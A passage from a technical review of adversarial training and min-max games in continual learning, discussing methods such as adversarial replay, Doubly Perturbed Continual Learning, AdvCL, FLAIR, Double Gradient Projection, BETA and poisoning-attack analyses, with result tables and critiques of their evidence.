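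Comparing the method with and without the adversary avoids that problem, but the version without the adversary is a weak baseline that scored below strong replay in seven of the nine experiments. On class-incremental split-MNIST, for example, the adversary added 5.4 points, but the first three only brought the method level with strong replay.

Krishnan and Balaprakash removed the adversary by holding its perturbation fixed. The result shows that changing the inputs during training helped their implementation, but not that the changes had to be adversarial. They did not test random noise of the same size, which can also keep a network from memorising its stored samples. They also did not give the version without an adversary an equal amount of computation, for instance as extra training steps, which might have helped considerably because training made only two passes per task.

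The split-CIFAR100 results also need replication for two reasons. The class-incremental score is 7 points above the domain-incremental one, even though the model also has to identify the task in the class-incremental setting. The standard deviation over five repetitions was surprisingly small for separately trained networks, at 0.00 in the domain-incremental setting and 0.03 in the class-incremental one, while strong replay varied by about 0.17.

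All of these scores are for unperturbed test images. Krishnan and Balaprakash did not attack the trained models, so their results do not show whether the game makes a model more robust.

### The graph version

In Raghavan and Balaprakash's graph version, the adversary can also change edge features and weights. They tested this version on three vertex-classification datasets, averaged their results across 100 runs, and took the competing methods' scores from an earlier paper.

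| Dataset | Forgetting, with the game | Forgetting, best competitor | New-task score, with the game | New-task score, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7.6 | 21.0 | 91.5 | 95.7 |
| CiteSeer | 3.6 | 17.1 | 90.3 | 81.8 |
| Reddit | 14.2 | 23.1 | 94.3 | 95.4 |

Forgetting was much lower on all three, though new-task performance was slightly lower on Cora and Reddit. But the adversary is very unlikely to have caused this, because its step size was 10⁻⁷ and the learner's was 10⁻³. Even with ten ascent steps per descent step, the adversary moved at about a thousandth of the learner's speed, whereas reliable convergence to a local minimax point usually requires the adversary to be faster than the learner.

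The optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients so that each step changes a value by roughly the step size. Over a task of 1,000 rounds, the adversary's 10,000 steps could therefore change each feature by at most about 0.001. Raghavan and Balaprakash point out that their double-precision arithmetic registers such small steps, but the resulting changes may still be too small to affect the model much. With perturbations this small, the four losses that the learner adds up are almost equal. Their sum is close to the plain replay loss times a constant, which Adam's rescaling cancels.

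For graph classification on the Mutag dataset, they ran an ablation with ten runs per version and settings from an automated search. The full method scored 89%, measured as 100 minus forgetting. Switching off the game led to a 14% deterioration, and using plain replay led to a 21% deterioration. However, the version described as having no game leaves out only the cost on perturbed weights and still includes the costs on perturbed vertices and edges. If that description is accurate, changing the weights contributed more than changing the inputs, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the inputs represent the next task. This ablation has no random-noise control either.

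### Later methods and their targets

Three later methods also train on perturbed data. *Retrospective Adversarial Replay for Continual Learning* (Kumari, Wang and colleagues, 2022) pushes stored samples towards new ones. *Doubly Perturbed Task Free Continual Learning* (Lee, Oh and Chun, 2024) starts from a worst case over inputs and weights but replaces it with noise and averaging. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) perturbs a language model's embeddings, the vectors that represent its input words.

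| Method | What changes | Direction of the change | Does the adversary maximise the learner's cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced Continual Learning | New and stored inputs | Up the gradient of H | Approximately, in several steps |
| Retrospective Adversarial Replay | Stored inputs | Towards the nearest new sample with another label | No, it minimises a distance |
| Doubly Perturbed Continual Learning | Hidden features and classifier weights | Random | In the derivation but not in the algorithm |
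| AdvCL, smoothing module | Embeddings | Up the gradient of the loss | Approximately, in one step |
| AdvCL, alignment module | Embeddings | Towards the previous task's average representation | No, it maximises a similarity |

### Moving stored samples towards new ones

When a learner starts training on cats, it is more likely to forget a stored image of a lion that looks a bit like a cat than one of a typical lion. A small memory may contain few such borderline images, so Kumari and colleagues create them.

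The learner first takes a trial step on the new batch alone, which gives weights θ′ at which the model has begun to forget earlier data. It then selects ten stored samples and pairs each with a new sample that has a different label and the most similar hidden-layer representation under θ′. It makes a copy of each stored image and alters it, within a small limit, so that its representation under θ′ moves closer to its partner's. The learner then returns to the original weights θ and trains on the new batch, the stored images and the altered copies. The copies keep their old labels, so an altered image of a lion is still labelled "lion" even if its representation under θ′ resembles a cat's.

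The method aims to find the set of pairs with the highest loss, but that would require perturbing every possible pair, so it uses nearest neighbours instead. The perturbation reduces the distance between the paired samples' features, which can raise the learner's loss less than attacking the loss directly. Suppose a stored sample has hidden features (1, 0), its partner has (0.5, 3), and the classifier uses only the first feature, so the margin is 1. If the features can move by 0.5, moving straight towards the partner only lowers the margin to 0.92, whereas attacking the loss directly would lower it to 0.5.

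Kumari and colleagues compared their method with random perturbations under the same budget, the control missing from the 2021 ablation. The learner saw each batch only once.

| Dataset and memory size | Plain replay | Random perturbation | Targeted perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-CIFAR10, 200 images: accuracy | 25.7% | 28.5% | 33.2% |
| Split-CIFAR10, 200 images: forgetting | 51.3 | 41.9 | 37.6 |
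| Split-CIFAR10, 500 images: accuracy | 31.9% | 38.3% | 40.4% |
| Split-CIFAR10, 500 images: forgetting | 39.0 | 30.2 | 25.1 |
| Split-CIFAR100, 10,000 images: accuracy | 26.0% | 26.3% | 29.8% |
| Split-CIFAR100, 10,000 images: forgetting | 17.1 | 14.4 | 10.8 |

The targeted version did best throughout, so the direction of the perturbation matters. But random noise produced a good part of the improvement, including 6.4 of the 8.5 accuracy points gained on Split-CIFAR10 with 500 images. Someone who compared the targeted version only with plain replay would have attributed all 8.5 points to the adversary.

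Solving the inner problem better, by using five or ten perturbation steps instead of two, made little difference to performance, perhaps because each sample starts out close to its partner. Variety seems to matter more when the memory is very small. With 200 stored images, blending pairs of them before the perturbation raised accuracy from 33.2% to 37.2%, while blending alone gave 24.9%, slightly less than plain replay.

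The perturbations help less when stored samples are selected by how much the trial step harms them. With that selection rule and 1,000 stored images, the perturbations reduced forgetting on Split-CIFAR10 from 19.1 to 14.1 but left accuracy at 45.3%. The same network reached 79.2% when it trained for three passes on all the data in shuffled order, far above every version that learned the data in sequence.

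### Changing what the adversary controls

The adversary can also choose a distribution of samples instead of perturbing each one separately. *Improving Task-free Continual Learning by Distributionally Robust Memory Evolution* (2022) applies distributionally robust optimisation to the replay memory, so the learner minimises its expected loss under the worst distribution near that of the stored samples. Gradient steps gradually make the stored samples harder, and some of these steps add randomness to explore more of the input space.

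This is one of the few methods in this group that was tested against an attack. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the attack used 20 gradient steps to change each pixel by between 1/255 and 10/255 of its range. The two best random variants beat plain replay by 4 to 12%, depending on the size of the attack. This gain is plausible because the learner had trained on inputs that gradient steps had made harder.

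Other methods give the adversary the weights. The learner then solves

min_θ max_ν J(θ + ν), with ‖ν‖ ≤ r,

where ν is a change in the weights and r limits its length. The solution tends to be a flat minimum, a point around which the cost rises slowly. This has a direct connection to forgetting. If J is the loss on old tasks and training on a new task moves the weights by at most r, then the old loss afterwards cannot exceed the inner maximum. For example, the losses θ² and 10θ² are both zero at θ = 0, but moving θ by 0.1 raises the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.1.

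The guarantee fails once the weights move farther than r. In the toy model of lions and cats, training on cats moved the weights from (1, 0) to (2, 1), a distance of about 1.41. A budget of 0.1 would have given no protection against that move. The learner would need either a larger r, which makes the problem harder, or a limit on how far the weights move during each task.

*Continual Learning by Modeling Intra-Class Variation* (2022) gives the weight perturbation a more specific target. The method copies the current weights, assigns random labels from the new task to stored samples, and adjusts the copy to predict those wrong labels. After each step, the method shrinks the change to the weights if that change exceeds the budget. The copy then behaves like a network that has begun to confuse old classes with new ones. As in Retrospective Adversarial Replay, the perturbation is designed to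 cause a particular kind of forgetting rather than the highest possible loss.

### A worst case replaced by noise

Lee and colleagues combine input and weight perturbations. Their learner receives a stream of samples without being told when one task ends and the next begins. They start from a constrained problem: lower the loss on the current sample without raising the average loss on past samples, and prepare for the next one. Since most past samples and the next one are unavailable, they derive a bound that uses only the current sample (x, y):

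L(θ; x, y) + λ max_δ L(θ; x + δ, y) + ρ max_{δ, ν} L(θ + ν; x + δ, y).

Here λ and ρ are weights, and ν changes only the classifier, the last part of the network. Lee and colleagues restrict ν to the classifier because earlier work found that the classifier changes more than the rest of the network when new data arrive.

The bound does not guarantee a low loss on old samples whose labels differ from the current sample's, even when the worst-case loss around the current sample is low. Suppose the current sample is a lion and the model confidently predicts "lion" for every input. No change to the input raises the loss on that label, yet the model has forgotten cats. In practice, the method still depends on replay, with a memory of 2,000 images.

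Computing both maxima for every sample would be slow, so the algorithm replaces them with faster steps. For the inputs, it adds noise to the features at a randomly chosen layer, with more noise for classes with a higher average loss, and then blends pairs of samples and their labels. For the weights, it keeps several classifiers, averages each one over training, and samples variations of them at test time.

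Lee and colleagues justify the noise by proving, under simplifying assumptions, that the resulting loss is approximately an upper bound on the adversarial loss for small perturbations. But the original bound requires allowing input perturbations as large as the distance from the current sample to any past sample or the next one. The proof does not cover perturbations that large, so the algorithm is only indirectly connected to the original worst case.

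It nevertheless performed well. The table gives results over five random seeds on CIFAR-100, divided into five tasks with no classes in common.

| Method | Accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 36.9% | 45.0 |
| Flat minima through weight perturbation (FS-DGPM) | 38.0% | 39.9 |
| Distributionally robust memory evolution | 39.2% | 41.6 |
| Doubly Perturbed Continual Learning | 45.3% | 37.7 |

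Training took about 1.5 times as long as plain replay, compared with 3.3 times for memory evolution, which computes gradients with respect to its inputs. The accuracy advantage was larger when all tasks contained the same classes in different proportions, with 47.6% accuracy against 24.2% for plain replay and 20.9% for memory evolution.

The method also manages its memory and step size differently from the others, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the perturbations. An ablation tests their effect more directly. Accuracy on the first test fell from 45.3% to 40.9% without the noise and blending, and to 41.8% without the multiple classifiers. Adding both to another replay method, BiC, raised its accuracy from 36.6% to 43.6%. These results concern ordinary accuracy and forgetting. Lee and colleagues did not compare their noise with an exact or multi-step adversary in the same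 system, so it is unclear whether solving the min-max problem properly would have done better.

### Adversarial embeddings in a language model

Liu and colleagues applied this approach to Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. They froze the model and used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. The model learned six tasks in sequence: detecting anger in tweets, classifying emotions, sorting news by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, summarising articles and writing headlines.

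AdvCL has three modules. The smoothing module is a real min-max problem. The adversary changes the embeddings of a quarter of each batch, within a budget of 0.1, to raise the loss, and the learner trains on the result. The alignment module changes an eighth of the batch to move the model's representations towards the previous task's average representation, and the learner trains on these samples with their correct labels. The third module has no adversary and only penalises representations that lie too close to the current task's average.

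| Version | Average score | Forgetting | Average score under attack | Forgetting under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 55.2 | 3.4 | 37.5 | 8.8 |
| With smoothing | 55.9 | 2.7 | 43.2 | 4.0 |
| With alignment | 55.4 | 2.2 | 39.3 | 5.1 |
| With all three modules | 56.6 | 1.5 | 44.2 | 2.8 |

The gain in ordinary performance is small for an experiment with 200 test examples per task and three random seeds. If all six scores were accuracies near 55%, the sampling error of their average would be about 1.4 points, as large as the gain. The versions share the same test examples, which makes the differences between them somewhat more reliable. The gain under attack, almost 7 points averaged over five kinds of attack, is much clearer. Four of these attacks perturb embeddings much as the training does, and the fifth changes words.

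Random perturbations gave an average score of 55.1 and forgetting of 3.4, practically the same as no perturbation, so they did not reproduce even the small ordinary gain. In the image experiments of Kumari and colleagues, by contrast, noise helped considerably.

A stronger adversary was not reliably better, however. With ten ascent steps instead of one, the average score stayed at 55.9, but forgetting rose from 2.7 to 3.9, more than without any adversary. The size of the budget had an irregular effect:

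| Budget | Average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.10 | 55.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.15 | 53.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.20 | 54.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.30 | 56.7 | 1.6 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that medium-sized perturbations conflict with performance on clean data without consistently smoothing the model, while larger ones do smooth it. Chance could also explain part of the pattern. Either way, lowering a harder worst-case loss does not necessarily reduce forgetting.

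The smoothing module also helped models that had no earlier tasks to forget. A model trained on all six tasks together improved from 52.9 to 56.3, and separate models for each task improved from 55.2 to 56.8 on average. Much of the module's benefit may therefore come from general regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting quirks of its training data, rather than from preparing the model for the next task.

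The alignment module is more closely related to continual learning, but its effect depended on the order of the tasks. In a second task order, alignment alone raised forgetting from 3.7 to 4.0, and from 8.5 to 11.1 under attack. All three modules together still reduced forgetting to 1.6, and to 1.2 under attack. The full method needed about 37.5% more computation than sequential training, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether using that computation for more ordinary training would have helped as much.

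## Training against attacks on the deployed model

An attacker who perturbs the inputs of a finished model moves after the learner, so the learner should minimise a worst-case cost. In continual learning, that cost has to stay low on the old tasks as well as the new one. At task k the learner therefore minimises

Φ_k(θ) + Σ_{τ<k} γ_τ Φ_τ(θ), where Φ_τ(θ) = E_τ[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E_τ is the average over the examples of task τ, and γ_τ is that task's weight. The adversary picks a separate perturbation for each example, so the sum of the maxima equals the maximum of the sum. The objective is therefore the worst-case cost of a single zero-sum game, however many tasks it covers.

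The sequence may instead consist of new attacks on a single task. The learner then minimises the loss under whichever known attack raises it most for each example. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) compares this setting to domain-incremental learning, because the labels stay the same and one classifier can serve for every attack. This setting is easier than a sequence of tasks in one respect, because the learner still has all its training images and the procedures for the old attacks, so it can regenerate any of the attacked images. In a sequence of tasks, it keeps only the old images stored in its replay memory.

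### Keeping accuracy but losing robustness

A model can lose its robustness to attacks while still classifying clean inputs correctly. For example, a linear classifier with weights (1, 0) has a margin of 1 on an old example x = (1, 1) with label +1, and a margin of 0.6 after the best attack that changes each coordinate by at most 0.4. If training on a new task moves the weights to (2, −1), the clean margin is still 1, so replaying the clean example reveals no forgetting. But the sum of the weights' absolute values has risen from 1 to 3, so the best attack now lowers the margin to −0.2.

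The learner has to store clean examples rather than attacked ones and attack them again as the weights change, because an attack computed for old weights can make an example easier under new ones. At weights (2, −1), the best attack moves the example to (0.6, 1.4). If the weights later become (−1, 2), that attacked copy has a margin of 2.2, which is larger than the clean example's. A fresh attack would move the clean input to (1.4, 0.6) and lower the margin to −0.2. With a ten-step attack, each replayed example requires ten additional gradient computations.

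Cho, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, point out that attacks on new examples can also damage old knowledge directly. An attack on a picture of a cat often works by raising the model's score for an old class, such as lion. To resist it, the learner pushes the lion score down, and may then fail to recognise real lions. Many continual-learning methods also use distillation, which trains the new model to reproduce the old model's scores and so pushes the lion score in the opposite direction.

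### New tasks under the same attack

Cho and colleagues combined adversarial training with several continual-learning methods. They divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The table gives results after the last task. AutoAttack is a standard collection of four strong attacks. The last column shows how far accuracy under a simpler 20-step gradient attack fell, on average, for the first four tasks after the model had learned them.

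| Method | Stored images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Change in robust accuracy since learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 0 | 19.0% | 16.3% | −72.4 points |
| Robust distillation (R-LwF-MC) | 0 | 40.2% | 14.8% | −34.1 points |
| FLAIR+ | 0 | 44.2% | 20.5% | −24.7 points |
| Robust replay (R-ER) | 2,000 | 52.0% | 23.9% | −58.0 points |
| FLAIR+ | 2,000 | 61.3% | 30.1% | −12.5 points |

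After adversarial training alone, the model could classify only the last two classes. Distillation doubled its accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy under attack fell slightly. On a similar sequence of house-number images, distillation gave 58.0% accuracy on clean images and 3.2% under AutoAttack.

FLAIR, the paper's own method, computes the loss on new examples from only the new classes' scores and leaves the old classes' scores to distillation. It also trains the new model so that the difference between its scores on the attacked and the clean input matches the old model's. For a small perturbation, this difference depends on the slope and curvature of the scores around the input, so matching it should preserve the flatness that adversarial training produced. FLAIR+ adds stronger data augmentation.

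The evidence that flatness explains the gain is fairly weak. Cho and colleagues measured how much the input gradients changed after later tasks, and their flatness term reduced the change from 0.96 to 0.58. But any change counts as forgetting under this measure, even one that makes the model flatter. Without stored images, the flatness term raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 15.8% to 17.0%, and adding augmentation raised it further to 20.5%.

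A method can also forget less because it learned less in the first place. Combining the final accuracies with the average changes shows that robust replay resisted the 20-step attack on about 71% of images from a task it had just learned, but on only 24% of all images at the end. For FLAIR+ with the same memory, the figures were about 43% and 33%. FLAIR+ therefore produced the more robust final model, but learned each new task much less robustly.

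Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, avoid storing images by restricting which weight changes the learner may make. Let X hold the inputs that old examples send to some layer, one row per example, and let ΔW be the change in that layer's weights. If

X ΔW = 0,

the layer's output on those examples does not change. An earlier method, Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), already used this constraint to protect ordinary accuracy. For robustness, the model's sensitivity to its inputs must also stay the same. Let J hold the derivatives of the layer's inputs with respect to the original image. Adding the constraint

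J ΔW = 0

at every layer keeps the sensitivity of the final output fixed too, provided the derivatives at the first layer do not change.

Double Gradient Projection stores the main directions in X and J after each task. During later tasks, it removes the part of each weight gradient that lies along these directions. A penalty on the size of the loss gradient with respect to the inputs provides the defence, so the projection only has to preserve its effect.

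J is too large to handle in full, so Ru and colleagues sum the derivatives over all pixels. They call the result a weak guarantee, and the linear example shows how weak it can be. Suppose an earlier layer passes the input (1, 1) on unchanged, and the next layer's weights change from (1, 0) to (2, −1). The output stays at 1 and the derivatives still sum to 1, so both constraints permit the change that destroyed the model's robustness. The full constraint would rule it out, and constraints from other old examples often would too, but the method still has to be tested by experiment.

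Each experiment used ten tasks. AutoAttack could change each pixel by up to 20/255 on Permuted MNIST and 2/255 on Split-CIFAR100. The changes in the table are again averages, measured from when the model learned each task.

| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | Change | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, no protection | 36.8% | −66 points | 14.1% | −75 points |
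| Permuted MNIST, GEM | 96.4% | −1 point | 12.1% | −73 points |
| Permuted MNIST, GPM | 97.2% | −1 point | 70.4% | −11 points |
| Permuted MNIST, Double Gradient Projection | 97.6% | −1 point | 81.6% | −1 point |
| Split-CIFAR100, no protection | 19.4% | −49 points | 10.3% | −45 points |
| Split-CIFAR100, GEM | 47.7% | −13 points | 21.2% | −33 points |
| Split-CIFAR100, GPM | 53.7% | −10 points | 34.4% | −13 points |
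| Split-CIFAR100, Double Gradient Projection | 48.0% | −13 points | 36.6% | −12 points |

GEM, which uses stored examples to adjust the direction of each update, is the clearest case of a method losing robustness while keeping its accuracy. On Permuted MNIST it kept nearly all its clean accuracy, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was about 78% just after it learned a task and later fell to 12%. The drop did not show up under a weaker test, an ordinary gradient attack, where the same model still scored 75.5% even with twice the nominal budget.

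Double Gradient Projection clearly helped on the digits. On the photos, it scored 2 points higher than GPM under attack but almost 6 points lower on clean images. Ru and colleagues suggest that protecting more directions leaves less room for learning. However, Liu and colleagues tested AdvCL under two gradient-based attack settings and did not find a simple trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

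The setting was also favourable. Each task had its own first layer, so the model needed each image's task label. The attack budgets were smaller than usual because, at typical sizes, every method, including Double Gradient Projection, lost much of its robustness after two or three new tasks.

### New attacks on the same task

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies a defender who learns of new attacks after deploying a model. To succeed, the defender may have a higher loss for a limited time after discovering an attack, but must then bring the loss below a stricter threshold. Retraining from scratch may take too long, so the defender fine-tunes the existing model.

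Let z_θ(x) be the model's logits, the scores it computes before turning them into probabilities, and let S_a(x) be the set of images that attack a can produce from x. The learner minimises the average of

max_{x′∈S_a(x)} L(θ, x′, y) + λ max_{x″∈S_a(x)} ‖z_θ(x″) − z_θ(x)‖.

The added term, adversarial ℓ2 regularisation, penalises the largest distance an attack can move the logits, whether or not the move causes an error. The images x′ and x″ may differ, but one adversary can choose both to raise the same total, so the game is still zero-sum. In the experiments, the adversary took ten steps to find x′ and only one to find x″, which saves time.

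The penalty comes from a bound on how differently two attacks can affect the same model. Let Φ₁ and Φ₂ be the worst-case costs under attacks 1 and 2, with Φ₁ the larger, and let d_a(x) be the largest distance attack a can move the logits of x. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and M₂ and changes by at most M₁ times the distance between two sets of logits. Then for n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

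Φ₁ − Φ₂ ≤ (M₁/n) Σ_i [d₁(x_i) + d₂(x_i)] + M₂ √(ln(2/ρ)/(2n)).

The proof has three steps.

1. For each example, take the difference between its worst losses under the two attacks. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of these differences can be from its expected value, which gives the last term.
2. Each difference is at most M₁ times the distance between the two attacked sets of logits.
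3. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the distance from one attacked set to the clean logits plus the distance from there to the other, or d₁ + d₂.

The proof contains a small error. The differences in step 1 can range from −M₂ to M₂, an interval twice as wide as the proof assumes, so the last term should be doubled. The classification error, which Dai and colleagues cite as a bounded loss, has no finite M₁ because it jumps at the decision boundary. Cross-entropy meets both conditions for a fixed network on a bounded set of images, though M₂ may be large.

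The bound can be very loose because step 3 ignores the direction of the attacks. One example is the linear classifier with weights (2, −1) at the input (1, 1), with the logistic loss, for which M₁ is 1. An attack that changes each coordinate by up to 0.4 can move the output by 1.2, and one that moves the input a distance of up to 0.5 can move the output by 1.12 in the same direction. The resulting losses are 0.798 and 0.754, a gap of about 0.04, but the bound is 2.32 even without the sampling term.

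More importantly, the bound limits the difference between the model's losses under two attacks, but not the losses themselves. A model that gives every image the same logits has no such difference and is useless. The bound also does not compare a model before and after fine-tuning, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not directly limit forgetting. The bound is a reason to try the penalty, but the case for using the penalty depends on the experiments.

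The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The model faced four attacks in sequence: ℓ2, which limits the total length of the perturbation; StAdv, which shifts pixels to new positions; ℓ∞, which limits the change to each pixel; and ReColor, which changes colours. It trained on the ℓ2 attack for 100 passes over the data, then had ten passes to adapt to each new attack. The table gives CIFAR-10 results after the first attack and after all four. The last column counts an image only if the model resists every attack on it.

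| Fine-tuning method | Clean, first | ℓ2, first | Clean, last | ℓ2, last | All four attacks, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 91.2% | 69.7% | 90.4% | 66.5% | 2.5% |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 89.4% | 69.8% | 90.5% | 61.6% | 19.2% |
| One known attack per batch | 91.2% | 69.7% | 86.6% | 68.8% | 29.4% |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 89.4% | 69.8% | 87.6% | 68.1% | 34.9% |
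| Worst known attack for each image | 91.2% | 69.7% | 83.6% | 66.2% | 36.0% |

Fine-tuning on only the newest attack caused severe forgetting. Accuracy under StAdv was 54.5% just after the model trained on that attack, but 11.2% after the model then trained on ℓ∞. With the penalty, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 47.3%. Replaying old attacks helped even more, and this was done in two ways. One used a single attack per batch and chose attacks that caused more errors more often. The other trained on the worst attack for each image.

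Much of the penalty's benefit came before any fine-tuning. After training on ℓ2 alone, the penalised model resisted all four attacks on 31.3% of images, compared with 1.2% for the unpenalised model. The three rounds of fine-tuning added less than 4 percentage points. Part of this robustness may be overestimated, because the StAdv and ReColor tests used a single 20-step attack, while the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tests used AutoAttack.

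Dai and colleagues also tried a second attack order: ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor, then ℓ2. The next table gives accuracy under all four attacks after each sequence.

| Dataset and first attack | One attack per batch | With penalty | Worst attack for each image | Worst attack, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 29.4% | 34.9% | 36.0% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 37.2% | 38.2% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
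| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 36.3% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 55.3% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 50.6% | 52.0% | 54.2% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 10.6% | 8.1% | 14.6% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 15.8% | 16.0% | 18.6% | 19.2% |

The penalty helped noticeably in two of the six sequences, made little difference in three, and hurt in one. Training on the worst attack for each image did better in five of the six, even without a penalty. It takes longer per round, since the learner has to run every known attack on every image. In the first CIFAR-10 sequence, though, both methods took about 27 hours in total, because the penalty slowed the initial training. The paper's appendix lists a shorter initial run, which would reduce the total with the penalty to about 21 hours. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks took 61 hours.

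A penalty using random noise worked about as well as the adversarial penalty during initial training, but not during fine-tuning. For a CIFAR-10 model initially trained on ℓ2 attacks, accuracy under twelve attacks combined rose from 0.1% to 5.9% with the adversarial penalty and to 6.2% with the noise penalty. When models were fine-tuned on ImageNette for 144 pairs of old and new attacks, the adversarial penalty usually raised the combined accuracy, by up to 8.7 points, while the noise penalty lowered it for many pairs.

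### Whether the game is really zero-sum

An attacker gains exactly when the learner's model makes a mistake, so the underlying conflict is zero-sum. The classification error is a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so in practice both players use a smooth surrogate, usually cross-entropy. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this suits the learner but not the attacker. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant, so the learner limits the error by minimizing it, but the attacker can raise it without causing a mistake, as Cevher's four-class example showed.

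They propose that the attacker should instead maximise

m(δ) = max_{j≠y} [z_j(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)],

the amount by which the best wrong class beats the right one. If any allowed perturbation makes m positive, the model is wrong there, so a perfect maximiser finds a mistake whenever one exists. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the best result. The learner still minimises cross-entropy on the attacked inputs. The players now have different costs, and the game is no longer zero-sum.

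How much this matters depends on the number of classes, K. By the definition of cross-entropy, its value at δ lies between

log(1 + e^m) and log(1 + (K − 1)e^m).

With two classes these are equal, so both attackers choose the same perturbation and the objection no longer applies. With ten classes, a mistake implies a cross-entropy of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, and a cross-entropy above log 10 ≈ 2.30 implies a mistake. The surrogate can mislead the attacker only when the cross-entropy is between these values.

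By the same inequality, if the learner could compute the inner maximum exactly, its worst-case error rate would be at most Φ(θ)/0.69, so Robey and colleagues go too far when they write that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness. This guarantee is uninformative once Φ(θ) exceeds 0.69, and real attacks find only approximate maxima, but BETA's guarantee also assumes a perfect search.

Theorists disagree about whether minimising a surrogate leads to the lowest possible error under attack. According to Robey and colleagues, two papers claimed that no convex surrogate has this property for linear models, and another disputed this.

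The experiments support the objection most clearly as it applies to measuring robustness. On CIFAR-10, a model trained in the standard way scored 45.9% against a 40-step cross-entropy attack but 43.6% against ten steps of BETA. For two other training methods, the difference was about 3.5 points. However, BETA requires more computation per step because it attacks each of the nine wrong classes separately.

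The advantage is less clear for training. At the best checkpoint, standard training and ten-step BETA training were almost equal, with accuracies of 43.6% and 44.3% under the most damaging of five attacks. At the last checkpoint, the accuracies were 39.5% and 44.1%. Standard training suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks and then falls as training continues, and BETA training largely avoided it. Stopping standard training early achieves nearly the same result but requires held-out data. A continual learner may have none left from its old tasks, so it could benefit more from BETA than these single-task experiments suggest. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the argument and describes BETA's robustness on CIFAR-10 as competitive.

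The strongest models in the same paper came from earlier work on surrogate-based training. The best of them scored 70.7% under AutoAttack and 70.8% under BETA, so its measured robustness was not due to a weak attack. This shows that training with a surrogate can work well, but not that it works better than training with BETA, because the model was a much larger network than the one used in the training comparison.

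Without the zero-sum form, Danskin's theorem no longer applies, because it requires the adversary's perturbation to maximise the learner's own loss. If the perturbation maximises m instead, the gradient of that loss includes an extra term for how the perturbation changes with the learner's parameters. The term vanishes when the perturbation stays at the same corner of the budget. Otherwise BETA training, which holds the perturbation fixed during the learner's step, follows only an approximate gradient. In class-incremental learning, BETA training also needs more computation with every task, because each new class adds another search for every image.

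## Poisoned training data as an online zero-sum game

Hu and Duan prove which poisoning attacks a learner can withstand when it controls the penalty on parameter changes, though one of their proofs has a gap.

### The players' moves

When task t arrives, the learner picks the matrix H_t, which sets the price of moving the parameters away from θ_{t−1}, and then trains on the data it receives. If the adversary attacks the task, those data contain a perturbation δ_t. The game at task t is

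min_{H_t} max_{δ_t} R_t(θ_t), with E‖δ_t‖² ≤ M.

M is the perturbation budget for one attacked task. R_t is the excess risk, the total expected loss on tasks 1 to t minus the lowest total any single θ could reach. The game is online because each task is a new round and the players cannot revise earlier rounds, although damage from those rounds persists in θ_{t−1}.

Neither player can compute R_t, which depends on the true distributions of all the tasks so far, so Hu and Duan replace it with a second-order expansion. Under this expansion, the adversary's best non-shifted attack (one whose average perturbation is zero) puts all its noise in the data direction to which the trained parameters are most sensitive. The expansion is exact for linear regression with altered labels. In general, though, the terms it drops include one of order ‖δ_t‖², the same order as the term it keeps, so a small perturbation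 does not guarantee a good approximation.

The convergence theorems for the two defences cover a much simpler setting, in which all tasks follow one linear model with the same true parameter θ* and the adversary poisons only labels. The risk is then the expected squared distance between θ_t and θ*. The formula for the best penalty also requires the matrices XᵀX of the different tasks to commute, where X holds a task's inputs, so that the problem splits into separate one-parameter problems, one for each direction.

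Because the tasks share θ*, they never conflict, which removes the main difficulty of continual learning. The theorems therefore describe how poison builds up over a sequence of tasks, but not how a learner should balance performance on an old task against performance on a new one.

### Attacks that rule out a guarantee

Hu and Duan classify attacks by three properties. Let T be the number of tasks and K the number that the adversary poisons.

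- An attack is frequent if K grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if K stays below a fixed number.
- It is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if M grows more slowly.
- It is shifted if the perturbation has a nonzero mean, given what the adversary knows when choosing it.

| Frequency | Size | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee possible |
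| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | No guarantee possible |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | Convergence if the learner rejects suspect tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | Not shifted | Convergence, with a penalty designed for the attack |

One parameter is enough to prove the two negative results. Suppose each task supplies a single label, θ* plus honest noise e_t, and the adversary adds δ_t. The update becomes

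θ_t − θ* = c_t (θ_{t−1} − θ*) + (1 − c_t)(e_t + δ_t),

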